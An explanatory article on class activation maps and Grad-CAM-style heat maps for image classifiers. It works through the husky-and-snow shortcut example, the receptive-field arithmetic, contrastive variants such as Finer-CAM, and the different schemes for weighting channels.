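# Class activation maps and image segmentation: showing which parts of an image a neural network relies on

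## How an image network turns pixels into a score

A class activation map is a heat map that shows how much each part of an image added to a neural network's score for one class, such as "wolf". Image segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to an object or a category. An image classifier returns only a score for each class, without showing which parts of the image produced it, so researchers use these two methods, often together, to find out which parts the network relied on. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation maps for convolutional networks, which were the standard image networks at the time and still make the idea easiest to follow.

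An image classifier can learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label is about. The usual example is a classifier that labels a husky a wolf because there is snow in the photograph. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) created this fault deliberately by picking 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, on values from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

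Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of the predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After they had also seen which patches of each image supported the prediction, three still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The group was small and the fault was obvious. In *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) describe a similar but unplanned case in an ordinary network. When they traced which parts of a mousetrap photograph were still represented in its last layer, they found the head of a mouse, which they attributed to how often mice and mousetraps appear together.

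### Pixels, filters and feature maps

Suppose a full-sized convolutional network mistakes the husky in the photograph for a wolf. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes a convenient example, a 16-layer network called VGG after their Oxford group. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel is three numbers (red, green and blue), so the photograph is 150,528 numbers in total. The network first subtracts the average colour of the training images from each pixel.

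The first operation is a convolution, which uses a small block of weights called a filter. In this network, the filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in each of the three colours, so it has 27 weights. The network places the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and stores the result. It then shifts the filter by one pixel and repeats. A border of zeros around the image lets the network centre the filter on the edge pixels too, so the results form another 224 by 224 grid, called a feature map or channel.

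A simple example is a 3 × 3 filter applied to one colour only, with weights of +1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right. Where bright snow (value 200) is to the left of the husky's dark flank (value 50), the sum is 3 × 200 − 3 × 50 = 450. On even snow it is 0. On the other side of the dog, where the dark fur is to the left of the snow, it is −450. The filter has the same weights at every position, so a high value indicates the same pattern wherever it occurs.

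After each convolution, the network applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The −450 becomes 0, so the feature map now marks one kind of edge but not its opposite. Without a step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to one large weighted sum, and extra layers would add nothing.

VGG's first layer produces 64 feature maps, one for each of its 64 filters. Each filter in the next layer covers 3 by 3 positions in all 64 maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges and colours. Later layers have up to 512 filters. Yu and colleagues grouped image patches by the values they produced in two of the network's layers. In the earlier layer, patches with similar textures, such as animal fur or water, formed groups. In the last convolutional layer, the groups corresponded more closely to objects, such as dog faces,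 insects and cars.

Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the network's error on labelled photographs. VGG was trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The labels identify what is in each photograph but not where it is, so if the ground predicts the label as well as the animal does, the network can lower its error just as well by relying on the ground.

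### What one cell of a late feature map draws on

VGG shrinks its feature maps between groups of convolutions by max pooling, which divides each map into blocks of 2 by 2 cells and keeps only the largest value in each block. Each pooling step halves the width and height, so four steps reduce them from 224 to 14. The table shows the size of the feature maps in each of the five groups of layers, along with the receptive fields that Yu and colleagues calculated.

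| Group of layers | Feature maps | Grid | Pixels between neighbouring cells | Receptive field of a cell at the end of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 × 5 pixels |
| 2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 × 14 |
| 3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 × 40 |
| 4 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 × 92 |
| 5 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 × 196 |

All of these steps roughly preserve position. A convolution puts its result where the filter was applied, and pooling merges only neighbouring values. If the husky's head is in the upper right of the photograph, the values that its ears and muzzle produce will be in the upper right of the 14 by 14 grid. Class activation maps rely on this record of position, which is rough because each cell stands for a tile of 16 by 16 pixels. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that maps on a 14 by 14 grid picked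 out the region that mattered in a photograph of a hand but were too coarse to resolve the boundaries of single fingers.

The tile is only where a cell belongs on the image. The pixels that can affect its value cover a much larger area, the cell's receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width for a network whose layers follow one another in a single line:

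width = 1 + the sum, over all layers, of (k − 1) × s

where k is the width of the layer's filter or pooling block, and s is the distance, in pixels of the original image, between neighbouring cells of the grid that the layer takes in. A filter of width 3 adds 2 pixels in VGG's first group and 32 in its last. Added up to the last convolution, the sum comes to 195, and the width to 196 pixels out of 224. Neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart, so their fields share 180 columns out of 196. A cell that sits squarely on the husky's face has snow in its receptive field, and its value may owe something to that snow. In later networks the field outgrows the image: Araujo and colleagues give 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a widely used successor to VGG.

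The pixels in a receptive field do not all count equally. If a row of pixels passes through three layers that each add up pairs of neighbours, four pixels can reach a given cell at the top, by 1, 3, 3 and 1 routes respectively. With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved this for simplified networks and then measured the effect in real ones. In a network for street scenes with a receptive field of 505 by 505 pixels, the area with appreciable influence was about 100 pixels across before training and almost 150 after it. That network had a different design from VGG, so the ratio does not carry over, but the result makes it reasonable to read a late cell as mostly, though not entirely, about its own neighbourhood.

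### Class scores and probabilities

VGG pools once more, to 7 by 7, and passes all 25,088 remaining values to three fully connected layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The last layer outputs 1,000 class scores (also called logits), each of which mixes values from every position. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with global average pooling, which reduces each feature map to its average over all positions. Each class score is then a weighted sum of these averages. If a feature map that responds to snowy texture averages 2.0, and its weight for "wolf" is 1.5, it adds 3.0 to the wolf score. Both steps only scale and add values, so the score can be split into contributions from each position, which a class activation map shows.

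A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(wolf) = exp(wolf score) / the sum of exp(score) over all classes

Suppose the network gives the husky photograph scores of 6 for wolf, 4 for husky and 1 for sled. If we ignore the other classes, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and under 1%. If changing the image lowers the husky score to 2 and leaves the wolf score at 6, the probability of "wolf" rises to about 98%. A region can therefore affect a class's probability without affecting its score, so a heat map of the probability can differ from a heat map of the score.

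Many heat maps also use gradients. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel, or to a cell of a feature map, is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays the same. It may not predict the effect of a large change, such as replacing the snow with grass.

### Where the object is, what contributed, and what the output depends on

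"What was the network looking at?" can mean three questions with different answers. One is where the object is. For the husky photograph, a good answer is the outline of the dog, whether the network labeled the photograph "husky" or "teapot". This task is called localization, and researchers score it against boxes or outlines that people have drawn. For example, *On Thin Ice* (2025), a paper on wildlife monitoring, measures the share of highlighted pixels that fall inside the box around the animal.

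Another question is which regions contributed to the score. The contribution of a position or region is the part of a class score that can be traced to it by arithmetic. For the husky, the wolf score of 6 might divide into 4.5 from the snow, 2.0 from the dog and −0.5 from some trees, which counted against "wolf". The contributions must add up to the score, and they depend on the layer at which we divide it. The 2.0 comes from cells that lie over the dog, but these cells have receptive fields of 196 pixels, so some of it may be due to nearby snow.

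Dependence is how much the output would change if a region were altered, so a good answer gives both the alteration and its result. Replacing the snow with grass might lower the wolf score from 6 to 2 while the husky score stays at 4, which would change the label. Filling the dog's outline with snow might lower the wolf score only to 5.5. The dog contributed 2.0, but removing it lowers the score by just 0.5 because the new snow adds a contribution of its own. Grey paint would probably give a third number. How much the output depends on a region therefore varies with what replaces it. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about every test that alters pixels.

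A heat map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network computed, whether or not it looks sensible to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), written about language systems, contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, and calls it dangerous to conflate the two. If a network identifies wolves by the snow around them, a map for "wolf" that highlights the husky's face is plausible but wrong. The correct map would highlight the snow, even though that looks like a malfunction. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, describe both possibilities in medical scans, where a map may highlight a lesion even though altering the lesion barely changes the prediction.

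Authors disagree on which computation a faithful map should reflect. Akter and colleagues define faithfulness by dependence, meaning that intervening on the regions the map ranks as important affects the output. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) defines it as the true contribution of each region, but measures it by masking regions, which tests dependence. The difference matters, as with the husky's 2.0 and 0.5, because a map can describe contributions exactly and still do poorly on a masking test.

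Localization and faithfulness can change separately in real measurements too. Akter and colleagues trained a network to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour in 3,064 MRI slices, with and without an added objective that rewards heat maps for staying consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. With the added objective, the share of cases in which the hottest point of the map fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of the heat inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. On three faithfulness tests that alter the image, one result improved, one got worse and one did not change. The study used one dataset and one random seed, so it doesn't show how often the two properties change separately.

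Both networks were right about pituitary tumours more than 94% of the time, but the hottest point on the map lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. The maps may have been inaccurate, or they may have correctly shown that the networks relied on parts of the image outside the tumour. Earlier work had found that the tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from such parts. Comparing the maps with the tumour's outline cannot show which explanation is right.

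## Class activation maps: dividing a class score among positions

To judge whether a heat map that misses the object is inaccurate, we need to know what the map measures. For class activation maps, we can answer this unusually precisely. In some networks, the class score is a sum in which every term belongs to a position, and the map shows the subtotal for each position. This arithmetic supports only part of Zhou and colleagues' description of the map as indicating "the discriminative image regions used by the CNN to identify that category" (CNN stands for convolutional neural network).

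### Swapping two sums

Zhou and colleagues used networks in which a single linear layer follows global average pooling. This layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pooled values, with separate weights for each class. They write the pooling as a sum over positions rather than an average, which only changes the scale of the weights.

Let f_k(x, y) be the value of feature map k at position (x, y), and w_k the weight of that map for "wolf". The network computes

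wolf score = Σ over k of [ w_k × Σ over positions of f_k(x, y) ]

In this order, the network adds up each feature map first and loses track of the positions. But w_k is the same at every position, and the order of addition makes no difference to the total, so the two sums can change places:

wolf score = Σ over positions of [ Σ over k of w_k × f_k(x, y) ]

The part in brackets now has one value for each position. These values are the class activation map for "wolf", and they add up to the wolf score.

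Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps, each on a 2 by 2 grid. One responds to the husky's ear, at the top left, and the other to the snow along the bottom. The husky weights are 1 for both maps, and the wolf weights are 0.5 for the ear map and 2 for the snow map.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear feature map | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
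| Snow feature map | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Husky map (1 × ear + 1 × snow) | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Wolf map (0.5 × ear + 2 × snow) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

If these are the only two classes, the network predicts "wolf" with a probability of about 88%, and 8 of the wolf score's 10 points come from the snow. Setting both snow cells to zero would lower the wolf score to 2 and the husky score to 4, so the network would predict "husky" instead. At this layer, a cell's contribution to the score is also a measure of how much the score depends on that cell, because the cell's value in the map is exactly the amount by which the score falls if we set that cell's features to zero and leave the other cells alone.

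Most networks use a true average and add a constant, called a bias, to each class score. Oh and Noh (2025) use this form in *Beyond Softmax*, where the class score is the average of the map plus the bias. The bias is the same for every image and isn't tied to any position, so it cannot appear in the map. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it had little or no effect on classification. *CAPE* (2024), a later variant, restores it.

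With global max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature map, the ear map would pool to 4 and the snow map to 2. Husky and wolf would instead tie at 6, and the second snow cell would not affect either score. Zhou and colleagues expected the choice of pooling to matter during training, because responding to more than the most distinctive part of an object raises the score with average pooling but not with max pooling. They trained a version of GoogLeNet, a network from Google, both ways. Its first guess was wrong for 35.0% of images with average pooling and 35.6% with max pooling, but the maps from average pooling located objects better.

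### Which networks allow the swap

We can swap the sums only if every step between the last feature maps and the class score is an addition or a multiplication by a fixed weight. VGG's original ending breaks this condition because it has ReLUs between its fully connected layers. Suppose a unit in one of these layers computes ReLU(ear + snow − 6). The result is 2 when the ear and the snow are both at 4, but 0 if either drops to 0. Since the 2 requires both, there is no single correct way to divide it between their positions.

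Zhou and colleagues therefore replaced everything after VGG's last convolutional layer with another convolutional layer with 1,024 filters, global average pooling and one linear layer, then trained the new network further on labelled photographs. Its first guess was wrong 33.4% of the time, compared with 31.2% for the original VGG. For AlexNet, an older network, the error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two more convolutional layers lowered it to 44.9%. GoogLeNet already had a suitable ending, but its last grid was only 7 by 7. Zhou and colleagues removed some of its layers to get a 14 by 14 grid, which raised its error rate from 31.9% to 35.0%.

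Rebuilding VGG lowers its accuracy, and the resulting map shows what the rebuilt network relies on, which may differ from what the original relies on. Many later networks, including ResNet-50, already end in average pooling and one linear layer, so they need no rebuilding. For networks that don't, researchers usually use gradients in place of the linear layer's weights, as Grad-CAM does.

### From cells to pixels

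The subtotals are exact for the cells of the last grid, but not for the pixels beneath them. The layer that Zhou and colleagues added to VGG increases the width of each cell's receptive field from 196 to 228 pixels, which is wider than the photograph. Anything the surrounding snow adds to the cells over the dog therefore appears on the dog in the map. If we painted over the snow, the cells over the dog would change too, and the wolf score might not fall by exactly 8.

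Zhou and colleagues enlarge the map to the size of the photograph to overlay it. For their version of VGG, this turns 196 values into 50,176, and the extra values come from the enlargement rather than from the network. A smooth edge around the dog's head is therefore not evidence that the network separated the head from its surroundings there.

Other changes for display also break the link with the score. Many later methods set negative values to zero, which hides evidence against the class. Rescaling each map so that its highest value is 100% is also common. *CAPE* points out that these rescaled values cannot be compared across classes, since a map that peaks at 4 then looks as strong as one that peaks at 40.

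### The same predictions from different maps

A more serious problem, which would remain even if every cell depended only on its own pixels, is that the maps can change while the class probabilities stay the same. The softmax depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Oh and Noh show that adding the same amount to one feature map's weight for every class shifts all the scores equally. The probabilities don't change, but every class's map gains or loses a multiple of that feature map.

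The table shows what happens to the husky and wolf maps when we lower the snow weight for both classes. A semicolon separates the top row of each grid from the bottom row.

| Added to both snow weights | Husky map | Wolf map | Scores (husky, wolf) | Wolf map minus husky map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 0; 2, 2) | (2, 0; 4, 4) | 8, 10 | (−2, 0; 2, 2) |
| −1 | (4, 0; 0, 0) | (2, 0; 2, 2) | 4, 6 | (−2, 0; 2, 2) |
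| −2 | (4, 0; −2, −2) | (2, 0; 0, 0) | 0, 2 | (−2, 0; 2, 2) |

The wolf score leads by 2 in every row, so the probability of "wolf" is always 88%. The three networks would also give the same probabilities as each other for any other photograph. Yet snow accounts for half of the husky score in the first row and none of it in the second. In the third row, the wolf map highlights only the dog's ear, the one feature that favours "husky" over "wolf".

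Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove more broadly that adding the same grid of numbers to every class's map, whatever its values, leaves the probabilities unchanged. This result covers all maps compatible with a prediction, but changing a particular network's weights can only add combinations of the feature maps it already has.

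The same problem also affects heat maps made from the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) show in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function of the image to every class score can change these gradients arbitrarily without affecting the predictions. They conclude that single class scores and their gradients "are meaningless on their own". To explain why such maps usually look sensible, they hypothesize that the class scores of an ordinary network also capture, roughly and unintentionally, how typical an image is of each class. In their experiments, training that strengthened this property made the gradients more structured and informative, and weakening it had the opposite effect.

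In ordinary networks, the shared part of the weights seems to be small. In *DiffGradCAM*, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025) compared Grad-CAM maps of the class score with maps of that score minus the average score of the other classes. They used 5,000 photographs and four networks trained on ImageNet, the standard collection with 1,000 classes, and found that the subtraction could reproduce the ordinary maps. The way networks are trained may explain this. Each training step raises the weights of some classes and lowers those of others, and with plain gradient descent these changes cancel out over all the classes. For each feature map, the average weight therefore stays at its starting value, which is close to zero when there are 1,000 classes. So the arbitrary maps in the table are possible, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce extreme cases.

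### Mapping the difference between classes

The last column of the table is the same in every row because subtracting one class's map from another's removes anything that was added to both. The difference also shows what raised the wolf score above the husky score, whereas the wolf map alone shows only what raised the wolf score. Here, the snow favoured "wolf" by 4 and the ear favoured "husky" by 2.

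An early form of this remedy appeared in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the attribution method DeepLIFT. This version subtracts a feature's average weight over all classes from its weight for each class, so a feature that supports every class equally gets a weight of zero. With many classes, though, the subtraction barely reduces the weight of a feature that only a few classes share. Fur and pointed ears support "husky" and "wolf" but not "teapot", so they would remain in the maps for both animals.

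Setpal and Liu subtract whole maps, one pair of classes at a time, and call the results ContrastiveCAMs. Together these maps determine the probability:

P(wolf) = 1 / Σ over classes of exp(−total of the wolf map minus that class's map)

In the example, the wolf class itself adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum and the husky class adds exp(−2) ≈ 0.135, which gives 1 / 1.135, or 88% again. Setpal and Liu also claim that a patch of the image has no influence on the prediction if all of these differences are zero at its position. This is true of the cell in the last grid, but the pixels beneath it can still affect the neighbouring cells.

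One experiment used difference maps to estimate how much of a prediction comes from the background. A ResNet-50 was trained on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. On average, 46% of the heat, counting positive and negative values alike, lay outside the bird. When the network was tested on birds in front of the wrong background, its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 41.7%, which is worse than guessing. The drop is good evidence that the network relied on the background, but the 46% is less certain, because the share was 59% in a version of the network with a 14 by 14 grid instead of 7 by 7.

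Explaining the probability instead of the score also gives a contrast. The gradient of P(wolf) is P(wolf) times the difference between the gradient of the wolf score and the average of all the class scores' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) considers the proof of this weighted contrast the main value of the method it examined. The contrast gives the strongest rivals the most weight, but the gradient is almost zero when the network is very confident, so *Not Just a Black Box* recommends working with the scores.

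Oh and Noh avoid the subtraction. They copy the final layers of a trained network and train the copy to answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class, while the rest of the network stays fixed. Each answer has its own probability, so adding a constant to all the scores would now change the output. They make the maps from the copy. In one test, they multiplied each image by its map and measured how much the network's confidence dropped. For ordinary class activation maps of bird photographs on ResNet-50, the average drop shrank from 44% to 14%, but for cars on VGG it grew from 31% to 44%. They also discarded the copy's negative weights, which may explain part of the improvement. The original layers still make the prediction, so the map explains a different classifier.

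### Finer-CAM

*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) had already derived contrastive heat maps from gradients. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to classes that look alike. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, Zhang, Gu and colleagues found that the ordinary maps for "blue grosbeak" and "grandala", another blue bird, were almost identical. Both highlighted the blue body, which raised both scores, although the birds differ mainly in the colour of their wings. According to *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers, most methods in this family differ in how they weight the feature maps, where they take them from and how they evaluate the result. Finer-CAM instead changes what the map explains, from the score of one class to the difference between the scores of similar classes.

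Instead of the score of the target class, Finer-CAM maps

score of the target class − γ × score of a similar class

where γ sets the strength of the comparison. With γ = 0, the result is the ordinary map, which often covers the whole object. Higher values concentrate it on details that distinguish the two classes. By default, Zhang and colleagues set γ to 0.6, average the results for the three most similar classes and then set negative values to zero. The method needs no retraining and no photograph of the other class, because it uses only the other class's score.

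For "wolf" against "husky", a γ of 0.6 gives weights of 0.5 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.1 for the ear and 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 for the snow. The map is (−0.4, 0; 2.8, 2.8), and removing the negative value leaves only the snow. If we first lower both snow weights by 1, as in the second row of the table, the snow cells are 2.0 instead of 2.8. The default γ of 0.6 therefore leaves 40% of any shared shift in place, and only γ = 1 removes it completely.

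The subtraction must also come before setting negative values to zero. In the third row of the table, subtracting afterwards would give (2, 0; 0, 0) − (4, 0; 0, 0) = (−2, 0; 0, 0), and the snow would disappear. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy results. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives an example where the difference between two class activation maps missed the head and wing that distinguished the classes.

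Zhang and colleagues tested Finer-CAM on five image collections of birds, cars, aircraft and fish. They trained a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They used a transformer version of CLIP, so the exact sum for pooled convolutional networks does not automatically apply. They blacked out the 5% of pixels with the highest values in the map and measured how much more the probability of the target class fell than the probability of the most similar class. On a collection of 525 bird species, this "relative drop" was 0.174 with Grad-CAM and 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The improvements on the other collections were also small but consistent.

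The standard deletion test removes pixels in order of their heat-map value and records how fast the probability of the target class falls. It showed almost no difference between the two methods. On the 525 species, Finer-CAM improved the result from 0.079 to 0.076 (lower is better), and on another bird collection both methods scored 0.024. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test is unsuitable because it doesn't involve the similar class and covers the whole image when the relevant details are small. That is reasonable, but their own measure tests for exactly what Finer-CAM is designed to find. The relative drop was 0.198 when they compared the target only with the network's second guess, which they acknowledge optimizes the measure directly. It was 0.174 when they used only the fourth guess, the same as without any comparison. The results show that Finer-CAM finds pixels that separate two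 chosen classes, but they are weaker evidence that its maps are more faithful in general.

Zhang and colleagues also report failures, in which both Grad-CAM and Finer-CAM highlighted large areas away from the object. The classifier had often misclassified these images, so some of the maps may have correctly shown what it relied on.

The result also depends on which class we choose for the comparison. For an Andean siskin, a mostly yellow bird, Finer-CAM highlighted the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of three other species Zhang and colleagues compared it with. This choice can also hide a shortcut. If snow raised the husky and wolf scores equally, a full comparison between the two classes would not show it, even if snow were the main reason the network chose either of them over "teapot".

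## Grad-CAM and other ways of weighting feature maps

The original class activation map multiplies each feature map by a channel weight taken from the network's last linear layer, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild VGG before applying the method. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) calculates the weights from gradients instead, so it can make maps for many kinds of convolutional network without rebuilding or retraining them.

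### The algorithm

A Grad-CAM map for "wolf" takes six steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and store the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the wolf score, before the softmax, with respect to every cell of these feature maps.
3. Average the gradients over all the cells of each feature map. This average is the feature map's channel weight.
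4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
5. Apply ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero.
6. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph and rescale it so that its highest value is 100%.

If the grid has Z cells, the weight in step 3 is

weight of feature map k = (1/Z) × Σ over positions of ∂(wolf score) / ∂f_k(x, y)

The gradients come from a backward pass, which works from the output towards the input, as in training. Here it can stop at the chosen layer, so computing a map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

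If the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, these steps reproduce the class activation map. Each cell of feature map k adds its value times w_k / Z to the wolf score, so the gradient is w_k / Z at every cell, and so is its average. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is therefore the class activation map divided by Z (196 for a 14 by 14 grid), and rescaling removes this factor.

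In other networks, the gradient depends on the photograph, and the cells no longer add up to the score. Suppose the class score is ReLU(ear + snow − 6), like the unit in VGG's original ending, and the ear and snow maps again total 4 each. The score is 2. A small increase in any cell raises the score by the same amount, so both channel weights are 1 and the map is (4, 0; 2, 2), which adds up to 8. If the snow map totalled only 1.5, the score and all the gradients would be 0 and the map would be blank. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weights a "partial linearization" of the layers above, meaning that the weights give a straight-line approximation of those layers around the current values.

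### Ordinary classifiers, captions and answers

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested Grad-CAM on an unmodified VGG. They drew a box around the largest hot region and counted an error if either the box or the predicted class was wrong. The error rate was 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for class activation maps on the rebuilt VGG. With five guesses per image, the rebuilt version did slightly better, at 45.1% against 46.4%. Gradient weights therefore located objects about as well as class activation maps did, without the loss of accuracy from rebuilding the network.

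Grad-CAM can use any output with a gradient in place of the wolf score. For a captioning network, Selvaraju and colleagues used the logarithm of the caption's probability. One caption mentioned a man and a pizza, and the map highlighted both but not a woman nearby. They also asked a visual question-answering network for the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for the answer "red" highlighted the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap.

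The Grad-CAM paper compared its maps with records of where people looked to answer questions about images. Across 1,374 pairs of questions and images, the rank correlation was 0.136, where 0 is chance. The paper describes the network as surprisingly good at finding the relevant regions, but this agreement is weak, and agreement with people is not evidence that the maps show what the network relied on.

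Grad-CAM maps are too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" rather than another cat. *Guided Grad-CAM* adds detail by multiplying the enlarged map, pixel by pixel, by the result of guided backpropagation. This older method computes gradients back to the pixels, but at each ReLU it passes on only positive gradients, and only where the ReLU's output was positive. The product shows the cat's stripes, ears and eyes. However, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave nearly identical pictures for "cat" and "dog". Grad-CAM therefore determines the region shown in the combined picture, and a sharp stripe inside it is weak evidence that the stripe itself raised the cat score.

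### Which layer to use

Grad-CAM usually uses the last convolutional layer because its feature maps respond to object parts and still record position. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from earlier layers of VGG were progressively worse at locating a cat. An early feature map may respond to edges all over the photograph, and a single weight for the whole map cannot separate a dog's edges from a tree's. In a 200-layer ResNet, the Grad-CAM maps changed little between most neighbouring layers but a lot where the network reduces the resolution of its feature maps.

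Even a small change of layer can affect the results. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, used the same masking test as Oh and Noh to measure the average drop in confidence on 50,000 photographs, where a smaller drop is better. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the drop was 13.8% with the layer just before the pooling and 16.9% with the last convolutional layer, although only normalization and a ReLU typically separate the two. On Swin, a transformer network, most methods did no better than random channel weights when Cai used an earlier normalization layer in the last block. It is therefore hard to interpret or reproduce a Grad-CAM map without knowing which layer it came from.

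### Other channel weights

Many later methods keep the weighted sum and change only the weights. In the table, g is the gradient of the class score at a cell of feature map k, f is the value of that cell, and S is the sum of all the values in the feature map.

| Method | Weight of feature map k | Cost after the first forward pass | Fault it was meant to cure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average of g | One backward pass | Need to rebuild the network |
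| Grad-CAM++ | Sum of g / (2 + S × g) over cells with positive g | One backward pass | Faint or missing objects and parts |
| XGrad-CAM | Sum of g × f, divided by S | One backward pass | Weak sensitivity and consistency |
| Score-CAM | Softmax of the class scores for the image masked by each feature map | One forward pass per feature map | Noisy or vanishing gradients |
| Ablation-CAM | Fall in the class score when feature map k is set to zero | One forward pass per feature map | Noisy or vanishing gradients |
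| Eigen-CAM | Entry k of the main direction in which the features vary | One matrix decomposition | Noisy or vanishing gradients |

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) reports that Grad-CAM often misses some objects when a photograph contains several of the same class, or highlights only part of a single object. In the paper's example, three feature maps on a grid of 80 cells respond to different parts of an object and are active in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is 1 at active cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller parts look fainter in the combined map. Grad-CAM++ weights each cell's gradient before adding and ignores negative gradients. In this example, weights chosen by hand make all three parts equally bright. The general formula gives 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, which are much closer to equal than Grad-CAM's values.

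Chattopadhyay and colleagues derive the formula from second and third derivatives, which usually require more computation. They avoid the extra computation by passing the class score through an exponential function. If the layers above contain only weighted sums and ReLUs, the second and third derivatives are then the square and cube of the score's gradient, times a common factor, and the formula simplifies to the one in the table.

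The example assumes that gradients are zero where a feature map is inactive. But with global average pooling, the gradient is the same at every cell, so small features do not get smaller weights in the first place. Applied to the earlier network with ear and snow maps, Grad-CAM++ gives the ear a weight of 0.5 and the snow a weight of 0.8. The wolf map becomes (2, 0; 1.6, 1.6), while the exact contributions were (2, 0; 4, 4). The hottest cell is now on the dog, although the snow supplied 8 of the wolf score's 10 points.

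Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested both methods on VGG and found an average drop in confidence of 36.8% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.6% with Grad-CAM. This measure tends to favour maps that leave more of the photograph visible. In Cai's tests, which used a different target output, the two methods were almost equal on VGG (22.4% and 22.7%), and Grad-CAM was slightly better on ResNet-50 (13.8% against 14.3%).

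**XGrad-CAM** gives more weight to gradients at cells where the feature map is active. It gives a weight of 1 to each of the three feature maps with 15, 4 and 2 active cells. Before the ReLU, the values in its map add up to the total of g × f over all cells and feature maps. This total equals the class score if the layers above use only weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, without added constants such as the −6 in the earlier example.

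Cai's results for XGrad-CAM varied greatly with the layer. On VGG, at a layer after a ReLU, its average drop was 20.4%, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 22.7%. On ResNet-50, at the last convolutional layer, before the ReLU, its average drop was 40.0%, much worse than Grad-CAM's 16.9%. A likely reason is that XGrad-CAM's formula divides by the sum of the feature map's values, which can be close to zero when positive and negative values cancel.

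**Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM.** A gradient can be zero even when a larger change would affect the class score. Eshghi and colleagues therefore say that gradients measure local sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM make larger changes and rerun the network. Score-CAM enlarges each feature map, rescales it, multiplies the photograph by it and records the class score. A softmax over these scores gives each feature map a positive weight. Evidence against the class therefore cannot appear as a negative weight, and even a feature map whose masked photograph gets a very low wolf score adds something to the wolf map.

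Ablation-CAM sets one feature map to zero at a time and uses the fall in the class score as that map's weight. This directly measures how much the score depends on the whole map, but the method then spreads the result over the map's cells in proportion to their values, without testing any cell separately. It also doesn't reduce to the ordinary class activation map. In a network whose class score is a weighted sum of the feature maps' totals, removing map k lowers the score by w_k × S, where w_k is the network's weight for that map and S is the map's total. A map with a large total therefore counts twice, once in its Ablation-CAM weight and again in its values.

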